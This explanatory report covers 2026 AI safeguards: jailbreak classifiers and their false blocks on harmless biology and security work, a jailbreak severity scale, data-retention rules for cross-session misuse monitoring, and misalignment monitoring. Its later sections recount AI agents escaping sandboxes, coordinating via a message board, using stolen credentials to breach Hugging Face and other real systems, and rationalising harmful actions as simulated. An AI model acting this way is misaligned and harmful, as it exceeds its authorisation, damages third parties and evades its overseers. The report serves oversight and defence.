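Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It had found that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and legitimate research can look very similar to weapons work. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The classifier Anthropic launched with also blocked people's questions about their symptoms or lab results.

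A developer can also reduce false alarms without moving along this trade-off by making the classifier better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should catch, consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The company also verified that the new classifier would "generally" still trigger on dangerous and dual-use research, but it gave no figure for how much of that research the classifier missed. The evidence that harmless users benefited is therefore stronger than the evidence that safety stayed the same. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

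### OpenAI's stricter limits for risky accounts

OpenAI also combines trained refusals, classifiers and a later search for misuse. With GPT-5.6 it added activation classifiers, which check the model's internal calculations for signs of misuse. For GPT-6 Astra, it put more work into the trained refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

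That would still be a high failure rate against a determined attacker, who can try again. Real attempts aren't independent, but if they were, and each had the same chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. OpenAI also seems to be describing only trained refusals, without the added protection of classifiers. The figures are good evidence that one layer improved, but they don't measure how often an attack would get through the whole system.

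OpenAI also varies Astra's safeguards by user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from accounts it judges to be higher risk. Its monitoring systems also consider more context when they check those accounts for cyber abuse. This is the reverse of trusted access, since suspected users get less access than ordinary ones. It could let a developer keep a narrower safety margin for everyone else.

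The disadvantage is that an error in assessing an account's risk affects all of that user's work. A security researcher who asks many legitimate questions about attacks could easily look suspicious. OpenAI did not explain in either announcement how it assesses an account's risk or whether it tells the user about the assessment.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Before launch, an outside partner tested Fable 5's safeguards with harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner used one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, the partner tested only single requests, and a real attacker can carry on a long conversation.

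Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only reached into the safety margin and unlocked routine defensive work.

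*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the US think tank CNAS, is less favourable to Anthropic. It describes reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. They had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks, and Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem.

Both accounts could be accurate, since an attacker can use information about a flaw even if several models could have supplied it. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that these results added little to what attackers could already get. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have worked on harder flaws. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but did not explain how it had presented the tasks to the weaker models. That matters because a model finds a flaw much more easily when someone points it to the right code.

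Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws, so the classifier probably does little to keep those results from an attacker. It is more useful if the technique could have gotten more harmful output from Fable. It also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic itself lists as benign, though the company did not say how many more.

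The fallback model came up again in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. The developer paddo (2026) pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, according to the system card, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests had run on the fallback model. This fits the design, which is meant to ensure that the attacks that do succeed reach only a weaker model.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

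When the Amazon report arrived, developers and governments had no agreed method for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

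Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and rate the finding CJS-0. The table applies the criteria to the Amazon case using the public accounts, and is not an official rating.

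| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero on Anthropic's account, because weaker models matched the results |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets or tasks the same technique works on | Probably above zero, because it yielded several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with language models an attack takes once the technique is known | Unclear; the researchers got one exploit demonstration |
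| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Low if only Amazon's researchers had it and kept it confidential; higher if several companies found it independently |

By Anthropic's account, the case is therefore CJS-0 regardless of the other three criteria. If an assessor thought the technique gave attackers even a small advantage, those criteria would count and the level would probably be higher.

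A jailbreak's rating can depend on a single judgement about what attackers can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A model that finds it today gives an attacker nothing new because scanners already detect it, as SecurityBrief UK also notes. This rule is sensible, but it gives a developer whose safeguards have failed a reason to look for weaker models that can do the same thing, so an assessor with no stake in the result should make the comparison.

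A shared scale would also help developers decide what to fix first. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes tests that one contributor ran on four frontier models. In two of them, simple, publicly known techniques could be combined into dozens or even hundreds of universal jailbreaks.

The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. OpenAI said on 1 September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by 10 November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed a CVSS-style system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's criteria. The proposal was not yet an agreed standard.

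### The competitive cost of blocking harmless work

A customer who chooses Fable and gets an answer from Opus has not received the model they wanted, and may try a competitor's. Anthropic said at launch that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure is an average over all users and doesn't show how often it happens to people in security or biology. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in his first tests of Fable 5, the system sent routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. This was one expert's early experience, but Anthropic lists incident response as benign.

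More users complained after Fable 5 returned in July. They reported blocked answers to basic biology questions and tighter restrictions on coding, and some believed the model itself had become worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking company found within a day that the model was the same and that the cause was a classifier passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic later published figures that show some of the performance lost to the safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line. paddo points out that the lost points came from tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. For version 5.2, Anthropic reports a gap of 0.7 points on a related test of scientific work, where Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The tests differ, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1% on the scientific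 test in Anthropic's comparison, so the safeguards lowered Fable's score there by much less than its 6.5-point lead over OpenAI's model.

Anthropic now presents fewer blocks as a product improvement. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before.

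OpenAI has the same problem. Before Astra's release, it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they could slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some that did not appear related to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work. Two days after its warning, OpenAI advertised Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. These statements are compatible because the model itself can refuse less often while the systems around it interrupt more work.

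Developers with weaker safeguards may avoid some of these complaints. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* still showed differences in November, when a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

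Most customers never attempt a jailbreak, so they notice blocked requests much more than weak safeguards. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduces an index that tries to measure both. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. A measure of refusals alone would rank a model that refused everything first. However, the index so far covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so a penetration tester or a virologist can't yet use it to find out which model would block the least of their work.

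## Monitoring customers' use without keeping their data

A safeguard classifier judges requests as they arrive, so an attacker can try to avoid it by spreading the work over many harmless-looking requests. Developers therefore want cross-session monitoring, an automated search for misuse that is visible only across many requests, sessions or accounts. This requires a record of earlier requests, but many businesses had zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, which prohibited keeping such a record. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI competed to offer a way to reconcile cross-session monitoring with ZDR.

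### What a check on one request misses

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A network administrator might ask any of these questions for routine work, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

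Other attacks depend on repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits hundreds of slightly altered copies of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. A system that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot detect the repetition. It would also struggle to catch a thief using an employee's stolen login, because the requests may look ordinary and only a change from the account's usual behaviour reveals the theft.

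A developer could keep less than the full text. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers even under zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. A developer could probably detect a crude best-of-N attack from one account by counting blocked requests. But classifier results wouldn't help with Houze's example, because the classifiers might flag neither conversation. Software has to compare the conversations' contents to connect them, so some content has to be stored for a while, though not necessarily by the developer.

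### The 30-day rule and the objections to it

Anthropic's first solution was to require 30 days' retention of all prompts and answers on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors, starting on 9 June. This didn't change anything for consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept those conversations. Businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) had to switch retention on to use the new models. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud platform, the retained data stays with the cloud provider.

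By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*.

These protections did not satisfy many regulated firms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains some of their difficulties. When a firm lets another company hold its data, it has to notify all its customers and update contracts. Many firms must also follow rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would not have the necessary clearance.

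CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* calls retention by the provider "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR, which is more accurate because the law restricts the storage of personal data but does not forbid it.

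The rule also deterred an organisation that evaluates models. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because it would have had to expose its private test questions.

In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and would threaten its commercial success, "especially if competitors do not follow". It nevertheless called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

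### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's change of course

OpenAI instead promised to keep offering zero data retention to eligible customers, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026). It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which searches for misuse across related interactions without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI criticised "some recent frontier-model deployments" that required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, but did not name Anthropic. According to The Next Web, The Wall Street Journal interpreted the announcement as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

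The next day, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff described a similar plan on X. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* quotes him as saying that customers' data would sit "in infrastructure you own and control", and reports that his post appeared to confirm earlier press coverage.

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which keeps the monitoring but lets customers store the data. The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. CX Today's headline, which says that Anthropic dropped its retention requirement, is less accurate. Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers, which must have taken longer than the 13 days between OpenAI's preview and the announcement. The preview may have affected when Anthropic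 announced EFS, but probably not its basic design.

EFS was not ready, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR in the meantime. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this to their internal business applications and says that the classifiers still apply. But Anthropic itself has argued that it can't search properly for attacks spread across several requests unless it stores those requests. It waived retention for these customers less than a month after calling it essential. These customers are probably less likely than average to be attackers, but Anthropic reports that thieves have stolen enterprise customers' credentials. OpenAI had the same gap because its existing ZDR safeguards evaluated each interaction individually.

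OpenAI introduced a wider privacy offer, Private Intelligence, on 29 September. It combines ZDR and Private Safety Processing with Private Inference, which isolates customers' data while the model runs. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 25 November chief executive Sam Altman announced a pilot of Private Inference with a small group of customers.

None of these systems was open to every business customer by early December. Anthropic listed EFS in its documentation among the arrangements it "now offers", but its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that applying does not guarantee access. OpenAI was advertising Private Intelligence as a product. Private Inference was still an alpha, or early test version, with no published price, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网, 2026).

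OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing for September. It is unclear whether the paper appeared, and neither account of the November pilot mentions one.

### Where the data goes

Suppose a bank uses Fable under EFS with all the optional controls switched on. An employee's request goes to Anthropic, the classifiers check it and the model answers. A record of the exchange then goes to the bank's cloud account. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or use of a stolen login. If it finds a worrying pattern, it alerts the bank, whose staff investigate.

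The bank can also hold its own encryption keys, called customer-managed keys, without which Anthropic's staff cannot read stored data. Anthropic's software still has access, since Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* tells customers to give an Anthropic system permission to encrypt and decrypt. But the customer's audit log shows Anthropic's calls to the key, and the customer can disable it. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* says that Anthropic then loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour. These instructions cover data that Anthropic stores, so the records in a customer's own account may work somewhat differently.

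Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data. Under EFS, customers can't submit new batches of requests or run Anthropic's hosted agents. EFS doesn't cover some other features, but they aren't reliably blocked. For example, a file uploaded through the separate file service stays with Anthropic until someone deletes it or it expires.

OpenAI's system also leaves content on infrastructure the customer controls. The company is developing an alternative in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with the customer's keys. In its existing key scheme, OpenAI generates a key for the data, and the customer's key service manages a master key.

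The larger difference is in who receives the alert. OpenAI's customers get the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. This reveals very little to OpenAI. With a hypothetical ten categories and four severity levels, it would learn which of 40 labels applied, but none of the text. Anthropic's announcement says that flags go directly to the customer, but doesn't say whether Anthropic also receives a label.

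| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on some platforms | Customer's cloud account, if chosen | Customer's infrastructure; encrypted OpenAI storage in development |
| Keys | Anthropic's by default; customer's for some organisations | Customer's, if chosen | Customer's for the OpenAI storage option |
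| What reads the content | Anthropic's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems |
| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | Customer; Anthropic's share is unclear | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Who reviews the content | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer's staff | Customer's staff |
| Who can cut off access | Anthropic can act against the account | Customer can disable its key; Anthropic can act against the account | OpenAI can act against the account |
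| Exceptions | Flagged content for up to two years; legal duties | Legal duties; possibly flagged content | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |

Anthropic's documentation lists the two-year rule for flagged content under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement", but the text beneath mentions only ZDR and health-data agreements, so it is unclear whether the rule covers EFS. If it does, Anthropic could keep the conversations that a customer would most want to control.

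The meaning of "zero data retention" has also changed. Anthropic now calls the original arrangement "Legacy ZDR", and under the EFS version "not stored" means that Anthropic doesn't store the data. EFS still creates a stored record that Anthropic's software reads. The company's claim, quoted by CX Today, that EFS offers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)" is therefore overstated.

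### How software can read what staff cannot

The DeepLearning.AI article points out that promising that employees can't see customers' content is different from promising that the developer's systems can't. Monitoring software has to read the content unencrypted at some point, but a developer can keep its staff from seeing it in two main ways.

The simpler way is to give the software a permission that no employee has, and to log every use of it. This protects against a curious employee, but the customer has to trust the developer not to change the permissions or the software.

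Confidential computing reduces how much the customer has to trust the people who run the machine. The software runs in a sealed area of a processor, and the hardware encrypts the area's memory so the machine's administrators cannot read it. Attestation lets the customer check which program is inside. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program. It releases the key that unlocks the data only if the signature is valid and the fingerprints match.

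Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is harmless. If the approved software copied whole conversations into its alerts, the fingerprint would still match. Someone independent therefore has to inspect the code, and again after each update, because any change produces a new fingerprint. These repeated inspections are awkward for misuse detection, which developers need to update as attackers adapt. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved challenges.

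*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says that customers also have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring systems. It concludes that these designs do not give the same guarantees as end-to-end encryption.

Private Inference uses confidential computing for the model itself. This protects data while it is being processed, whereas ZDR is only a promise to delete it afterwards. An OpenAI job advertisement, *Software Engineer, Private Computing*, confirms that the company builds on this technology, but OpenAI did not say in its August announcement whether Private Safety Processing uses it. Anthropic did not mention confidential computing in its announcement of EFS. As of August, according to the DeepLearning.AI article, neither company had explained how its software would read the data, disclosed its criteria for unsafe use or published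 an independent audit.

### Nine real alerts among a thousand

Neither announcement says how often the monitoring misses an attack or flags harmless work. False alarms matter because they can far outnumber the attacks caught. In an invented example, customers have 1,000,000 sessions with a model, of which 10 are malicious. If the system catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it flags 9 malicious sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones.

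| Invented figures | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 1,000 | about 998,990 |

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real, even though the system correctly clears 99.9% of harmless sessions. Catching the tenth attack would barely change that share. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alerts, so roughly one alert in 12 would be real.

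A record of past activity can help reduce false alarms. Suppose a second detector examines each account's history and has the same error rates as the first. If the system raises an alert only when both detectors fire, and their errors are independent, it catches about eight of the ten attacks and raises about one false alarm. In practice the gain would be smaller because the errors are not independent. A penetration tester's legitimate work, for example, could easily trigger both detectors.

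Someone still has to review the alerts, and EFS moves that work to customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security teams that the alert queue "is now yours to staff". At 15 minutes each, 1,009 alerts would take one person more than six working weeks to review.

The customer's staff have some advantages, since they can ask the employee concerned and know whether the company had scheduled a penetration test. If 200 customers share the sessions in the example equally, each gets about five false alerts, a manageable number.

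But the nine real alerts go to at most nine customers, so at least 191 customers see only false alarms. Staff who have dismissed every alert so far may well dismiss the first real one. A reviewer at the developer would see all the alerts and could learn what a real attack looks like. Under the new systems, the developer may not find out whether an alert was correct unless the customer chooses to share this, which makes the detector harder to improve.

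The monitoring is also weak against attacks spread across several customers. A thief with stolen logins from five companies could carry out part of an attack through each, leaving each company with only a fragment of the evidence. OpenAI might notice similar labels from the five accounts, but its staff could not compare the contents. Anthropic says that detection requires correlating data "across time and accounts", but does not specify whether EFS does this across different customers.

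### When the customer is the misuser

Alerting the customer works best when the customer is the victim. A company wants to know about a stolen login, and usually about an employee who is misusing the model. But if the company is a front for a criminal group, the alert goes to the people who planned the attack and reveals what the monitoring detected. They could also disable the encryption key, although Anthropic could presumably then cut off their access to the model.

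Anthropic has other defences against such a customer. It checks eligibility before granting EFS, and its classifiers can still block individual requests. It can also withdraw the temporary ZDR arrangement in response to misuse, but it has to learn of the misuse first. If Anthropic does keep flagged content under EFS, it could investigate a malicious customer, but honest customers would lose some of the privacy it has promised them.

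OpenAI is better placed here because it receives a label whether or not the customer cooperates, but it cannot check whether the alert is right. In the invented example, acting on every alert would disrupt about 1,000 harmless sessions to stop nine malicious ones. OpenAI could wait for repeated or severe alerts, or invite the customer to share the content. However, a law firm that had done nothing wrong might be legally unable to share it, and a malicious customer could edit it first.

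### Who should hold the record

Data that a developer stores can be stolen or demanded by a court. In 2025, the court hearing a copyright suit by The New York Times made OpenAI keep conversations that were due for deletion, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never had their data. Storing records with each customer reduces what a break-in at the developer would expose, but gives every customer another sensitive archive to protect. Neither company had said by August whether a court could demand those records in a suit against the developer.

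The DeepLearning.AI article also objects to letting the developers decide what counts as unsafe. It prefers the practice of large cloud providers, which it expects to look at customers' data only under a warrant or similar legal process. However, an AI developer has a stronger reason to monitor than a provider of ordinary storage, because its model can find unknown flaws and write attacks. The developer also has a reason not to publish its exact criteria, since doing so would help attackers avoid them. An independent auditor could examine the criteria and the error rates in confidence.

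Customer-held records are better for a regulated firm than the 30-day rule, but they make detection weaker, mainly for attacks that span several customers and for customers who are themselves malicious. The arrangement therefore suits a well-known bank better than a newly registered company the developer knows little about.

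## Monitoring what the model does on its own

A model can cause harm even when its user has asked for nothing harmful. Many customers now use frontier models as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by running commands and using other software. An agent with access to a company's computers might delete files without being told to, or use a password it found because that was the quickest way to finish. Checks for customer misuse might not catch this, so developers have added misalignment monitoring, which automatically checks for actions the model takes without authorisation.

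OpenAI first encountered the problem during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, as its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and began to monitor whole runs. It published this account on 20 July, one day before it disclosed a much more serious failure.

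### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not yet know which model the agent used (Willison, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models were responsible and had broken in during a test.

The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar scale that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, where a model must attack software and retrieve a secret text called a flag. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the classifiers that protect its public products. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service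 for installing software packages.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in May, agents in earlier training runs began leaving each other notes in this service. By July, agents that should have worked separately were using it as a message board to share what they found. On 8 July they exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, found users' login credentials exposed online, and used these together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. OpenAI's technical report states that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

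The agents were trying to pass the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but they believed that the grader also checked the method, so they continued the attack for days. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check the method, so the extra work gained them nothing. Some agents declined to take part. Another noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but proceeded when a different agent posted a go-ahead.

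OpenAI already had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before acting, but had not run the software on these evaluations. The company believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring techniques using what it learned from the same investigation, so the result is weaker evidence about failures OpenAI hasn't seen before.

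An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. An internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop the run.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For models of GPT-6 Astra's class, the rule also covers all other tool use. After a severe alert, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also isolated its sandboxes more strictly and paused some training. In October the evaluation organisation METR reported gaps in the internal monitoring that OpenAI had used as of 21 July. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation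 of models at least as capable as Astra.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The tests used environments run by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. As at OpenAI, the models ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

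The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised each time that the system was real, and continued.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.
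- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic saw some sign that newer models behave better, but cautioned that its evidence was three isolated cases, not a controlled comparison.

At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributed them to two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep believing what suits its task. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions to achieve a narrow goal. By then, the UK AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on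 the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain that case.

### What OpenAI's monitor does for customers

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it extended misalignment monitoring to customers' work. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitoring system reads the model's chain of thought, its actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs. It looks for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by moving sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes.

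Suppose a user asks Astra to tidy up a folder of test data, and Astra starts deleting a live database. The monitor runs alongside the work without approving each step in advance, so some records may be gone before it reacts. If it flags the problem as potentially severe, it can pause or end the conversation. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may then see an explanation, review what Astra did and decide whether to resume with monitoring still on. Through the API, the interface that companies use to build Astra into their own software, the task stops and the customer can't resume it.

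Coverage through the API is also less complete. OpenAI does not monitor one interface this way, because Astra cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. In some other set-ups, the system can't link separate requests into one record, so it can send an alert but can't pause the task. Business customers can have alerts from all three products sent to their security teams. Because OpenAI keeps its zero data retention promises under this system, some users won't get a detailed explanation of why their task stopped.

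OpenAI describes the computing cost as "significant" but gives no figure. The monitor can also stop legitimate work, and OpenAI warned that this could happen to agents that run for a long time. Long tasks are among those for which people most want a strong model, and a false alarm several hours into one could waste much of that work. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the system card gives a false-alarm rate, so customers can't easily tell whether the protection is worth the interruptions.

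Anthropic has described stricter controls for its own training and testing. In its internal cyber evaluations, a classifier checks for attempts to escape the sandbox or unexpected internet access. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar classifier monitors higher-risk training environments, and Anthropic reviews most other internal use of its agents afterwards. Outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must commit to similar real-time monitoring. Anthropic was preparing companion rules for partners that use Mythos 5, but it did not present these controls as a service for ordinary customers.

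Google's CodeMender follows a set procedure, which probably leaves the model less room to act unexpectedly than an open-ended agent has. However, this procedure does not replace monitoring for agents that do other kinds of work.

### Do newer models overstep less often?

OpenAI regards monitoring as a second layer of protection and relies mainly on the model's own behaviour. Its tests, and one of Anthropic's, show large improvements:

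| Test | What counted as a failure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Attacking a decoy outside the assigned task | GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.4% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Office tasks with OpenAI's default rules on asking for confirmation | Unauthorised purchases, data leaks and similar outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol: 8.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 3.0% |
| Simulation of 54,218 Codex tasks | A flag for seriously misaligned behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73 flags (0.135%) | GPT-6 Astra: 34 flags (0.063%) |
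| Weakened sandbox | Using credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Mythos 5: 39% | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

OpenAI designed the honeypot test after the Hugging Face incident. It took some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks and planted a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which a model could get only by attacking something outside its task. OpenAI reported a result of 56% for Sol before the launch, and an updated version of the test later produced 59.6%. Both results are for Sol without its production safeguards. In a related experiment, OpenAI found that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up and instructions could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer.

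Astra's result of zero is encouraging, especially since OpenAI did not train it on honeypots built to resemble this test. But the test involved only two decoy services, and the UK AI Security Institute got a different result when it gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected its actions.

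The Codex simulation is closer to everyday work. OpenAI took past tasks from its own employees and had both models redo the final turn of each conversation, while another language model simulated the software tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor then rated each result from 0 to 4, where level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

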